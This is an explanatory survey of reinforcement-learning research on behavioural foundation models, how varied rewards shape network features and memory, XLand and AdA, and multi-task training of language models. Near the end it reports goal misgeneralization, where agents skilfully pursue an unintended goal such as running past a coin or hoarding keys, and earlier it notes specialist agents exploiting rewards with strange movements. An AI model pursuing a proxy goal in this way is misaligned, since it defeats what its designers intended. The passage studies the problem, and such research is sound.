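A behavioural foundation model is a single policy that people can direct towards many tasks after training, by giving it a reward, a goal or a movement to copy. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues trained one called Meta Motivo to control a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). Ordinary FB is poorly suited to this body because random exploration mostly produces falls, and FB tends to collapse to a few useless policies when trained on poor data.

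To solve this, they added about 29 hours of human motion capture. The recordings contain body positions but no actions or rewards. Averaging B(s) over a recording gives a code z for the policy that would produce similar movements. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the recorded states from those visited by the policy with that code, and the agent earns a bonus for making them hard to distinguish. The agent collects its own data by practising random codes, goals and recorded movements.

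Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model on 45 rewards, 50 target poses and 990 unfamiliar movements, without further training. They compared it with agents trained separately on each task, and with other agents trained once for many tasks:

| Test | Trained on each task | Meta Motivo | Larger version | Best other multi-task agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward collected | 250 | 152 | 180 | 106 |
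| Poses reached | 98% | 48% | 66% | 44% |
| New movements tracked | 94% | 83% | 84% | 91% |

The smaller version of Meta Motivo, with 25 million parameters, averaged 73.4% of the specialists' performance across all the measures. On rewards it achieved 61%, and the larger version, with 288 million parameters, achieved 72%. The gap with the specialists is widest for poses, but a goal-conditioned agent trained only to reach poses did no better than Meta Motivo. Much of that gap therefore seems to come from using one network for many goals, whatever the method.

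Fifty human judges who watched videos of the same tasks rated Meta Motivo about as successful as the specialists on reward tasks, and more natural in 83% of comparisons. The specialists had found strange movements that scored well, since a reward for moving forward doesn't specify how a person walks. The motion recordings supply that information, but they also make the model somewhat less general. It does poorly on tasks unlike the recordings, such as moving on the ground, and it can't navigate or handle objects because it perceives only its own body.

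A planner that ran at test time with access to the true simulator collected 18% more reward than the smaller Meta Motivo, but it took at least 30 minutes for a 300-step episode. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including the time to compute z_r.

To separate the effect of data from the effect of practice, Tirinzoni and colleagues trained a version of FB on all 30 million transitions that Meta Motivo had collected, for the same number of updates but without letting it act. It did substantially worse than Meta Motivo, so good coverage was not enough. The agent also needed to try out its policies and correct its mistakes.

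### From simulation to a real robot

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) applied the same approach to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It trained the policy in simulation while randomly varying masses, friction and other physical properties, and gave the policy a short history of its observations so it could adapt to these changes. Compared with an idealised version that had full information and fixed physics, the deployable model was about 2% worse at tracking movements, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at collecting rewards.

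Part of the loss on rewards may come from estimating z_r. Different random samples of states gave different codes for the same reward, and for one reward, a few of these codes led to very poor behaviour. A slightly wrong code would rarely change the best action in the three rooms, but it may make a humanoid fall over.

On the real robot, the same model followed dances and walking movements, held target poses, and responded to rewards for speed or arm height. Adding a reward for walking backwards to one for raising the arms made the robot do both. It also got up after people pulled it to the ground. Li and colleagues give no success rates for these tests, so the tests show that the approach can work on hardware but not how reliably.

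When the first code works poorly, the agent can search for a better one without changing the network. With an extra 4 kg attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds, but after a search over codes it balanced for more than 15. A similar search reduced the error in tracking a leap by 29%. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) likewise argues for searching the family of policies after the initial estimate of z. Adding a search means the method is no longer strictly zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the search needs new experience of the task.

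Other behavioural foundation models don't use FB. *Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2025) builds on work that trains a goal-conditioned policy to copy an existing controller (distillation). Training hides parts of the command so that the policy learns to act on whatever kind of instruction it gets. *OMG* (2026) notes that the skills in all these models stay close to low-level movement, and adds a separate system that turns language, audio or human motion into movements for the robot to follow. For tasks like these, a reward over body positions specifies only the last step in turning what a person wants into what the robot does.

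## How varied rewards shape a network's internal features

Forward-backward networks store information about the dynamics because their training objective requires it. Most goal-conditioned agents have no such objective and use an ordinary network, whose hidden layers turn the input into values or actions. Training on many rewards may still cause those layers to encode information about the environment, because all the tasks share them.

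### What shared features have to contain

In a common design, the last hidden layer describes each state s with K numbers φ(s), called its features. Each task has its own list of weights w, called a head, and the value of a state for that task is φ(s)·w. The two-stream UVFA has the same form, with ψ(g) as the weights. A table of one task's values is therefore a weighted sum of K columns, one per feature. As Lyle and Rowland (2021) point out in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, the values can be exact only if some choice of weights reproduces the true values. With many tasks, the same K features have to reproduce every task's values.

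For a fixed policy π, the values for a reward R are M^π R, where M^π = (I − γP^π)^(-1) is the successor measure. This matrix is invertible, so ten linearly independent rewards produce ten linearly independent tables of values, and representing them exactly takes at least ten features. With as many independent rewards as states, the network needs as many features as states. But this doesn't show that the features encode the dynamics, because a layer that only gives each state its own label is enough, and the heads can hold all the information about where the agent goes.

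The dynamics affect the features when K features are too few to represent the values exactly. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The values M^π R then have the covariance matrix M^π(M^π)ᵀ. The K features with the smallest average squared error are the top K principal components of this matrix, which are also the top K left singular vectors of M^π. These are the K patterns over the states that account for the most variation in value.

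Take a building with two rooms upstairs and two downstairs. An agent wanders at random. At each step it has a 45% chance of ending up in each room on its own floor (including the one it is in) and a 5% chance for each room on the other floor. With γ = 0.9, the patterns are:

| Pattern over the rooms | Factor λ per step | Weight 1/(1 − γλ) | Share of average squared value |
|---|---|---|---|
| all four equal | 1 | 10 | 87.1% |
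| upstairs against downstairs | 0.8 | 3.57 | 11.1% |
| one upstairs room against the other | 0 | 1 | 0.9% |
| one downstairs room against the other | 0 | 1 | 0.9% |

The best two features are a constant and the floor, so the network can't distinguish rooms on the same floor. If one upstairs room has a reward of 1, the true values are 3.89 there, 2.89 next door and 1.61 downstairs. With these two features, the network's best estimate is 3.39 for both upstairs rooms and 1.61 for both downstairs rooms.

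If the agent were equally likely to go to any of the four rooms, the floor pattern would have a weight of 1, like the last two, and there would be no reason for the second feature to represent the floor. The features therefore carry information about how rarely the agent changes floors. However, they depend on the kernel only through P^π, which averages over the policy's actions. Two buildings can have the same P^π, and so the same best features, even if individual actions have different effects in each.

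### Whether training finds these features

Even when a best set of features exists, training may not find it. Lyle and Rowland studied this for a fixed policy, a table of features, and heads that stay at their random starting values. With no reward, bootstrapping shrinks each pattern in the features at a rate of 1 − γλ, so the features come to reflect the environment's structure even as they shrink toward zero. In the four-room building, after ten units of training time, 37% of the constant pattern is left, 6% of the floor pattern and 0.005% of the other two.

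Random rewards prevent this collapse. Lyle and Rowland prove that, as the number of random rewards goes to infinity, each feature converges to the value function of a random reward. These features are weighted towards the leading singular directions but don't match them exactly. In the four-room building, the patterns would appear in each feature with average squared sizes in the ratio 100 : 12.8 : 1 : 1.

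Adding more policies doesn't help in the same way. Under the same assumptions, a network that predicts the values of several policies develops features as if it had learned only about their average, unless the heads for different policies start out in separate subspaces. Training the heads along with the features also changes which features develop. In a simulation of a four-room grid with no reward and 20 trained heads, one feature first resembled a smooth pattern over the rooms, then became jagged.

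Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, let the heads adapt and found that the features depend on the training method. If the network learns from complete returns (Monte Carlo training), its features converge to the leading singular directions of the table of values. With bootstrapping, they tend towards sets of patterns, each of which P^π maps into the same set. The two results agree when P^π is symmetric, as in the four-room building, but can differ widely otherwise. In a cycle of three states, each leading to the next, two features trained by bootstrapping keep rotating indefinitely, although they remain equally useful for learning values.

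Le Lan and colleagues also bound the error in the feature directions a network learns from random rewards. With Monte Carlo training, getting this bound below ε takes at least 1/ε² more rewards than features, or 100 more for ε = 0.1. The kind of reward matters too. In a four-room grid, random indicator rewards did worst overall with Monte Carlo training but often did well with bootstrapping, where unscaled Gaussian rewards did worst. Mutually orthogonal rewards did best with both methods once there were enough of them.

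Extra rewards had helped agents well before this theory. In 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced UNREAL, an agent that learned, alongside its main task, to change the pixels in each part of its screen as much as possible and to predict its next reward. It learned tasks in 3D mazes about ten times faster on average than the previous best agent. Lyle and Rowland added heads for random rewards to a deep Q-network and tested it on Atari games. The modified network did well in games where rewards were rare, especially Montezuma's Revenge, and often improved in other games, though its training was unstable in Seaquest. In harder versions of three games that left out the common rewards, no agent learned to play well.

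Proto-value networks (Farebrother and colleagues, 2023) extend this approach by learning features from many random indicator rewards, each active in a set fraction of states. A simple linear head on these features can then learn to play Atari games. Le Lan and colleagues compared rewards of this kind with three other kinds as pretraining for a four-room grid and a car in a valley. All four sped up later learning, and the best two depended on the environment's dynamics, one through the singular directions of M^π and the other through clusters of states that tend to follow one another. This supports the theory, but faster learning is only indirect evidence about what the features contain.

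### Memory for a goal that arrives later

An agent that sees only part of the state has to rely on memory, and varied goals affect what it must remember. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) argues this, partly to repair Conant and Ashby's theorem. In its setup, an agent receives some data about a hidden state and stores a summary. Later it learns which "game" it has to play, meaning how its action and the hidden state determine its reward. It then has to act using only the summary and its knowledge of the game.

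Suppose an agent goes through a door blindfolded and hears a noise. Depending on the noise, it should believe that it is in room A with probability 0.6, 0.7 or 0.9. If it is rewarded only for guessing the room correctly, it should always guess A, and its memory can treat the three noises alike. Now suppose it may also have to choose between a fixed payment and a prize of 1 that it gets only if it is in A. If the payment is 0.65, it should choose the prize when the probability of A is 0.7 but not when it is 0.6. If the payment is 0.8, it should choose the prize when the probability is 0.9 but not when it is 0.7. To choose correctly with either payment, it must remember which of the three noises it heard.

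The general proof has two steps:

1. *Different beliefs need different summaries.* A varied enough set of games includes, for any two beliefs, at least one game in which the best action differs. An agent that plays every game perfectly must act differently there, so its summaries must differ.
2. *Equal beliefs need only one summary.* If two pieces of data justify the same belief, the same actions are best in every game. An agent that stores as little as possible will give them the same summary.

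The summary therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior (the probabilities the agent should assign to each hidden state given its data), though it can encode the posterior in any form. The first step holds even if the agent has plenty of memory, so every perfect player keeps at least the posterior. The second step requires the agent to minimise what it stores, which ordinary training doesn't enforce.

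The timing of the goal is just as important. Most goal-conditioned agents receive their goal at the start of an episode, so they can discard any information that goal doesn't require. Wentworth's argument applies better to their weights than to their memory, because training ends before new goals arrive. Even for the weights, it covers only the distinctions that those goals require.

Perfect play is also a strong assumption. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces it with low average regret, where regret is the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent loses. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening after one history and a 30% chance after another, and the agent has to bet on whether it will happen. Betting on the less likely outcome loses (0.7 − 0.3)/0.7, or 57%, of the best possible success rate. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories,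 it bets on the event with the same probability q each time. It then picks the less likely outcome with probability 1 − q after the first history and q after the second, so its average regret is about 29% for any q. An agent with lower average regret must remember the two histories differently. If the chances were 52% and 48%, however, confusing the histories would lead to an average regret of only about 4%, so a fairly good agent could still confuse them.

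Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that doesn't know which of several environments it is in. If two of them require different actions in the same state, a near-optimal agent must arrive there with different memories. Suppose the agent always reaches that state after five steps, a wrong action there costs at least 0.5 in value, and the agent's overall value is within 0.03 of the best possible in both environments. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two distributions of memories is at least

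1 − 2 × 0.03 / (0.9⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 0.80

on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

This result requires much less than a world model, because one bit of memory can record which of two environments the agent is in. Yamin and colleagues also prove that the local transition probabilities can be approximately decoded from memory, but only if the memory already suffices to predict the values of a rich family of one-step test goals. Most of the result follows from that assumption. The proof resembles recovering a kernel from Q-values, with the memory in place of the state.

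### Separate directions for separate variables

Training on varied tasks also affects how a network arranges the information it stores. In a disentangled representation, each underlying variable, such as an object's position or colour, has its own direction in the activations, so a simple probe can read one variable without interference from the others. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract Representations Emerge Naturally in Neural Networks Trained to Perform Multiple Tasks*, gave networks inputs that mixed several variables. Networks that learned multiple tasks developed disentangled representations, with both supervised and reinforcement learning, and could then learn new tasks from few examples.

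Vafidis and Bhargava (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, explain why this can happen. Suppose the hidden state is a point on a map, and each task is to decide which side of a straight line the point is on. The network receives noisy evidence over time, so the right degree of confidence depends on how far the point is from the line. An accurate confidence therefore gives the distance to that line, and the distances to two lines that aren't parallel fix the point. With D hidden variables, the network needs D lines in independent directions.

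Vafidis and Bhargava confirmed the prediction in recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next in their activations. The networks could predict the hidden variables even for inputs unlike those in training, and transformers did especially well. The tasks involved classification rather than action, so the results are evidence only that varied tasks can organise a network's representation of the current state. A model of what actions do starts from that representation but must also predict how actions change the state.

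### The learning objective also matters

Two agents can learn the same task and still end up with different features. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained agents in a branching maze with six left-or-right choices on the way to the goal. One agent used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns values, and the other used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which mainly adjusts the policy. Their networks were identical apart from the output layers, and both learned to solve the maze.

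Halvagal and colleagues then measured how similar the activations were for pairs of positions. DQN gave similar activations to positions that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze, such as mirror images with left and right swapped. PPO gave similar activations to positions that share the same best action. The two groupings overlap little. 2.4% of pairs are equivalent by symmetry and 30% share a best action, but only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are also symmetric.

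DQN and PPO also collect data differently, so Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent, SARSA, which learns values but collects data as PPO does. In a smaller version of the maze, its features resembled DQN's, so the difference in features seems to come from what the agents learn to output. On selected Atari games, agents whose features reflected the environment's symmetries transferred better to new tasks.

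DQN's features group symmetric positions, which have equal values for this goal, so they are an example of value equivalence inside a network. A goal in one arm of the maze would give mirror-image positions different values, and DQN's features would have to separate them. PPO's features need only separate positions where the best action differs for some goal. The maze experiment used one goal, so it doesn't show whether training on many goals would make DQN's and PPO's features more similar.

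### Features from the agent's own skills

An agent can also create its own varied rewards. In contrastive successor features, the agent draws a random direction z to represent a skill. It receives a reward of (φ(o′) − φ(o))·z for moving from observation o to o′, where φ gives the features of an observation, so with each skill it tries to change the features in one direction. At the same time, the agent trains φ so that a classifier can identify the skill from o and o′.

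*Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions the features equal the true state up to a linear map. If the true state is a position (x, y), the features might be (2x + y, x − y), but not (x³, y). The skills must point in enough directions to span the state space, and each must lead to distinguishable changes. A policy that acts completely at random fails the second condition because its movements don't depend on the skill.

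The proof also assumes that every change of state has the same length, that changes cluster around the direction of the skill, and that overall they are equally common in all directions. Reizinger and colleagues support these assumptions with earlier measurements of changes in the learned features, but the assumptions are about changes in the true state. A walking robot can't change its true state equally easily in every direction.

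Their experiments with simulated animals and robots are therefore useful as a separate test. A linear map recovered the true state well from the learned features, even for a robot that received only camera images. With images, though, changes in the features matched changes in the state only moderately well, and a model of the dynamics has to predict those changes. When a four-legged robot trained with a small, fixed set of skills, it explored less and its features matched the state less closely. With fewer features than state variables, the match was also poor, but the robot still did well on new tasks, so good performance didn't require features from which the whole state could be linearly decoded.

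For some purposes, recovering the whole state isn't desirable. If the state includes the weather, random rewards will sometimes depend on it. Because weather changes slowly, it will be among the leading patterns of M^π, although the agent can't affect it. In *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) study empowerment, an objective that leaves out such things. An agent's empowerment is the greatest amount of information its choice of skill can carry about its future state. An agent that can reliably bring about any of four distinguishable outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment. The weather doesn't add to this total because no skill changes it.

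To maximise empowerment, the agent trains a network to infer the skill from a starting state and a later state. The network learns forward features, which group starting states from which the agent can bring about the same futures, and backward features, which group later states that the agent reaches in the same ways. For example, a spot beside a locked door and the same spot beside an open door can share backward features because the same routes lead there, but their forward features must differ because the agent can go through only the open door. Backward features therefore suit goals, since reaching a goal depends on how the agent can get there.

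Bastankhah and colleagues prove that both sets of features can ignore anything irrelevant to control, and that under further conditions they keep everything relevant. They also found that the features helped agents collect more reward when observations contained heavy noise. The proofs assume that the network infers skills perfectly and that its features contain no unnecessary information. When these assumptions hold, the agent learns a model of what it can influence, which may be much less than the full kernel.

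### From probes to interventions

A probe may find information that the agent never uses. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, and the agent goes through the door whenever h₁ is positive. If h₂ encodes the colour of the walls, a probe can recover the colour perfectly even though changing h₂ never changes what the agent does. A powerful probe may also compute something that the network never computed. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare the results with those from an untrained network.

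In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach given coordinates in simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, but they reached about 95% of goals in unfamiliar houses and used roughly the last 1,000 steps of experience. The researchers could decode maps of the surrounding space from the agents' memories. They also gave one agent's final memory to a second agent, which used it to take shortcuts along the same journey. This shows that the memory held useful spatial information, but not that the first agent used all of it.

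The maps left out detours the agents had made while exploring. This fits Wentworth's argument, because the agents knew their goal from the start and had no reason to remember dead ends for a later goal. The agents also practised with many different goals, but the experiment had no comparison group that practised with only one, so it can't show how much that variety contributed.

Bush and colleagues tested directly whether their Sokoban agent uses the information encoded in its activations. They first trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route that the agent had not yet taken. They then added the vectors learned by the probes to the agent's activations to encode a different route, and the agent often followed it.

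Interventions can also mislead. A large change may push activations outside their normal range and disrupt behaviour for reasons unrelated to their content, so a random change of the same size is a useful control. If a change has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. The Sokoban agent's reward function stayed the same throughout training and only the puzzles varied, so its planning can't have come from varied rewards. A demanding task with many layouts was apparently enough to produce it.

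## Whether practice on many goals yields general competence

The Sokoban agent learned to plan from a single reward, so varied goals aren't necessary for every general skill. They might still be sufficient. The theorems about values and choices suggest an argument:

1. If an agent does well on enough varied goals, its values or choices determine the transition kernel, at least approximately.
2. The kernel is enough, in principle, to work out the best policy for any goal in that environment.
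3. An agent that practises enough varied goals should therefore become able to achieve any goal.

The first two steps hold under the conditions that earlier sections described, but the conclusion needs more.

To be generally competent, an agent must be able to use the information its Q-values contain. In the three-room example, exact Q-values for reaching A, B and C encode the door's probabilities, but they don't include Q-values for "reach A without entering B". If the agent treats this goal as a version of "reach A", it will value the door at 0.97 instead of 0.7, and take it even if a safe route worth 0.81 is available. Planning in an extracted model would avoid the mistake, but the general ability would then come from the planner.

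Training also has to succeed. The theorems assume an agent that already does well on many goals, and don't show that practice will produce one. Finally, conditions after training have to resemble those during training. If the door starts to behave differently, the agent's knowledge is out of date. An agent that has misunderstood what its goals refer to may also use accurate knowledge to pursue the wrong thing.

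### One reward in a rich environment

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) expect general intelligence to come from one reward in one sufficiently complex environment. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. They argue that many different rewards would lead to similar abilities, so the choice of reward may matter little.

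This is compatible with the finding that a single reward can leave the kernel undetermined, because a richer environment can take the place of many goals. Suppose a nut appears in a random room of the three-room building, the agent can see where it is, and the only reward is 1 for reaching it. The full state now includes the nut's room as well as the agent's. When the agent is in C and the nut is in A, the door has a value of 0.97, the same as for an agent with the goal "go to A". The agent's values for this one reward therefore contain the same information as those of a goal-conditioned agent.

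However, the agent has no reason to learn about anything that never affects its access to nuts. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that a single reward can produce knowledge and imitation, but doubt that it can teach an agent to generalise to new tasks. An agent that has observed only one reward signal has no basis for adapting when that signal changes significantly. They propose giving the agent a separate reward for each objective, so that it can learn about all of them while pursuing one.

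They also point out that adding objectives together rules out some compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for food and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. If the weights on food and safety add up to 1, the balanced policy always totals 4 and the better of the other two totals at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the agent prefer the balanced policy.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, an agent might be free to turn left or right at two junctions, as long as it always turns the same way. If "always left" and "always right" both earn the highest possible reward from either junction, then left and right must be equally good at each one, so turning left at one and right at the other is just as good. Adding more rewards of this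 kind would still leave this task out, unless the state recorded the agent's earlier turns.

Silver and colleagues give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that learning will fail in some artificial environments. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that discovered new openings in Go from a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. But DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) points out that AlphaZero had to train separately for each game. AlphaZero shows that one reward can produce many skills within a game, which is much narrower than general intelligence.

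### XLand

DeepMind's alternative was to train one agent on a vast range of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues built XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own tasks. A task combines a layout, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of any other players. Goals are logical combinations of simple conditions. For example, a goal might be to hold a purple sphere or get a black pyramid onto the orange floor. The agent receives its goal as an input and earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which the goal is met.

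Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Stooke and colleagues then tested the final agent on tasks it had never practised. It earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. On 90% of the test tasks, it reached at least 82% of a reference score calculated from a fixed set of trained players.

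The agent also adapted quickly to hand-designed tasks. Without further training, it earned 39% of a generous upper limit on the reward. After another 100 million steps on each task, which took about 30 minutes, it earned 77%. An agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps averaged 9% and usually earned nothing. This is good evidence of transfer, but the first agent already had 2,000 times as much experience. A comparison with an agent that had the same amount of experience on fewer tasks would have better tested the effect of variety.

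The agent learned nothing useful from varied tasks without two additional methods. Because most random tasks are too hard or too easy to learn from, the system kept choosing tasks that suited the agent's current ability. Early in training, it also rewarded the agent for achieving a goal and then undoing it, which encouraged exploration. In a later stage of training, removing only the task selection reduced performance on the hardest tenth of tasks by about 65%.

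One of the agent's failures shows how its experience limited it. Stooke and colleagues placed a target on the far side of a chasm, and the agent had to build a ramp to reach it. The agent fell in and couldn't get out. No training world had contained a place the agent couldn't escape from, so even after millions of tasks it had no reason to avoid one.

The agent's activations also represented the world selectively. A goal with several alternatives could involve many relations between objects, and the researchers could decode whether the agent had achieved the alternative it was pursuing, but not the state of all the relations in the goal. The agent apparently kept track of what mattered for its current plan, which is less than it would need to know to achieve any goal it might be given.

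### AdA

The physical rules in XLand stayed the same, but DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to discover new rules during each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version of XLand in which objects can combine. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together and be replaced by a purple cube. The agent may not know the rule, but it gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. Its network's weights don't change during these attempts.

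AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 new tasks. On 30 tasks designed by hand, its scores rose about as quickly as those of human players. One exception was a task that required using one object as a tool to move another. People could do this but AdA couldn't, and such situations were extremely rare in its training.

The researchers also varied the number of training tasks. One pool contained 200 million tasks, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games, and the other contained 25 billion, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games. Networks of the same size scored better on new tasks when trained on the larger pool, especially on the tasks where the agent did worst. The improvement was greater for the larger of two networks. Since a game specifies both the goal and the rules for combining objects, this comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from varied goals.

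### More rewards from the same experience

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) separates the effect of varied rewards from the effect of varied experience. Simulated robots collected experience only by pursuing one main task, but learned from that experience under many different rewards.

Rewards for robots often have several components. Suppose the main reward is speed minus 0.1 times the energy used. A step with a speed of 2 and an energy use of 5 then earns 1.5. If the energy penalty is four times as large, the same step earns 0. The agent stores speed and energy separately, so it can calculate either reward later. Half of the training examples use the main reward and half use an alternative, and the network receives a code for the reward in use. The method resembles hindsight relabelling, but it changes the reward function instead of the target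 state. It requires no extra experience or network updates.

Across 23 control tasks, the method raised final performance on the main task and average performance during training by about 10%. On nine tasks with camera images, final performance rose by 10% and average performance during training by 17%. Nauman and colleagues also added the method to an agent that was already learning several tasks with a simulated dog. The agent reached 80% performance after about 200,000 steps, 2.3 times as fast as without the method.

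In another experiment with the dog, they compared four ways of training:

| Training method | Experience | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one task | one |
| Varied rewards | one task | several |
| Varied experience | four tasks | one |
| Full multi-task | four tasks | several |

Varied rewards and varied experience each improved on ordinary training, and full multi-task training did best. The benefit of practising many tasks therefore comes partly from visiting more states and partly from learning what the same events are worth under different rewards.

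Nauman and colleagues removed the alternative rewards one at a time in eight humanoid tasks. Including a reward improved performance by 2% on average, but the effect ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. Rewards that were less correlated with the main reward tended to help more (r = −0.41). This fits the mathematics of value equivalence, in which a reward that nearly duplicates another adds little information. The evidence is only a correlation across 48 pairs of rewards, though, and the study didn't test what the networks knew about the dynamics.

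The size of the value network also mattered. The extra rewards gave no improvement when it had 0.3 million parameters, but they did when it had 2.5 million. A network has to represent the values for all the rewards it learns from, and a small one may not have enough capacity.

The agents also gained some ability to pursue the alternative rewards without practising them. In three tasks, average performance on these rewards rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Performance was lower when the requested behaviour was further from the main task, because the agents had less relevant experience. Agents that explored under many rewards did better on the alternatives but worse on the main task. Exploring under many rewards can therefore be a disadvantage when the designers care about one task and experience is limited.

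### Language models trained on many tasks

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models by training them with reinforcement learning on large collections of "environments". The word can be misleading. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it only for the states, actions and transition kernel, and counts the reward as part of the task.

By this definition, *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) varied tasks. Each of its 400 environments consists of a program that generates one kind of problem, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and a program that checks the answers. The model answers without running code. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a piece of text. This works the same way in every environment, so the dynamics don't vary.

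Zeng and colleagues trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of these problem types, using the same training set-up each time. They then tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other types. For all four models, each increase in the number of training types improved the results. A single type can generate unlimited problems, so training on fewer types reduced the variety of the problems but not the number available.

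This is some of the clearest evidence that practising more kinds of task improves performance on new kinds, but it doesn't support the explanation in terms of dynamics, because the model has little to learn about what happens when it adds a word. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the problems teach general methods, such as breaking a problem into parts, checking the result and backtracking after a mistake. Varied practice can therefore produce general skills even when the transition kernel is trivial. The experiment used only one collection of each size, so the results for the smallest collections may depend on which problem types they contained.

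The model also needed problems of suitable difficulty, as the XLand agents did. When the hardest sorting problems were too easy, the model stopped learning once it had mastered them. When difficulty ranged very widely, few problems were useful at any given time. Zeng and colleagues therefore made each type of problem harder once the model got 90% of its hardest current problems right. With 256 types, this worked better than drawing problems from a fixed range of difficulty.

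A test of transfer to standard benchmarks started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on about 136,000 varied problems. Training on all 400 task types raised its average score across six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original problems raised it by 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing time. The new problems also differed in content and in how their difficulty changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of task types.

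*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared a model trained on 20,000 coding problems of one kind with a model trained on 20,000 coding problems of four kinds. The second model did better on mathematics tests.

Environments that agents act on through software tools differ in their dynamics, because each tool changes a stored state in its own way. *EnvFactory* (2026) compared training on 50, 75 and 85 such environments. Scores on a tool-use benchmark rose with each increase, but rose more from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The paper describes this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the first gain would probably have been larger even if every environment had helped equally.

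### When the environment changes

No number of goals in one environment can prepare an agent for every change to that environment. Suppose a lamp beside the door in the three-room building is on 70% of the time, and the agent can't touch it. The door leads to A whenever the lamp is on and to B whenever it is off. The lamp might control the door, or a hidden timer might control both.

Both explanations give the same transition kernel, and therefore the same values and best actions for every goal. They make different predictions if an electrician wires the lamp so that it stays on. Suppose the goal is to reach A without entering B, and there is also a safe corridor to A that takes three steps:

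| | The lamp controls the door | A timer controls both |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, lamp on | door leads to A | door leads to A |
| Before the change, lamp off | door leads to B | door leads to B |
| After the change | door always leads to A | door leads to A 70% of the time |
| Value of the door after the change | 1 | 0.7 |
| Value of the corridor | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best choice after the change | door | corridor |

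To choose correctly as soon as it learns of the change, the agent needs a causal model, which specifies what directly affects what. The kernel contains some causal knowledge, since it gives the effects of the agent's own actions. If one of those actions switched on the lamp, the kernel would show whether doing so affected the door. But the kernel doesn't give the effects of changes the agent can't make.

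Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) proves a general result about agents that have to choose well after learning how their environment has changed. If such an agent's losses stay small across a large enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the variables that matter for its reward. The model is more accurate when the losses are smaller, and exact when the agent always chooses perfectly. The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's choice switches, as with the either-or goals, but it varies the mixture of changes to the environment instead of the goal.

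The theorem covers single decisions in which the action doesn't alter the other variables that determine the reward, so it doesn't apply directly to agents that act over many steps. The main distinction still matters for those agents, because the agent in the lamp example could be perfect at every goal in the original building and still have no way to tell the two explanations apart.

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) concludes that designers should vary an environment's rules as well as its tasks, because adding tasks within one environment doesn't generally train an agent to adapt to others. Even if designers know where they will use the agent, they can train it on many slightly different versions of that environment. The agent then has to work out which rules apply and update its behaviour, as AdA did with hidden rules. It can still fail if the real environment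 changes in a way unlike anything it practised.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

An agent may also keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

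"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward in every training level. More levels of the same kind couldn't have separated them, just as we couldn't work out where the door leads from more Q-values for goal C. In another game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent went on collecting far more than it could use.

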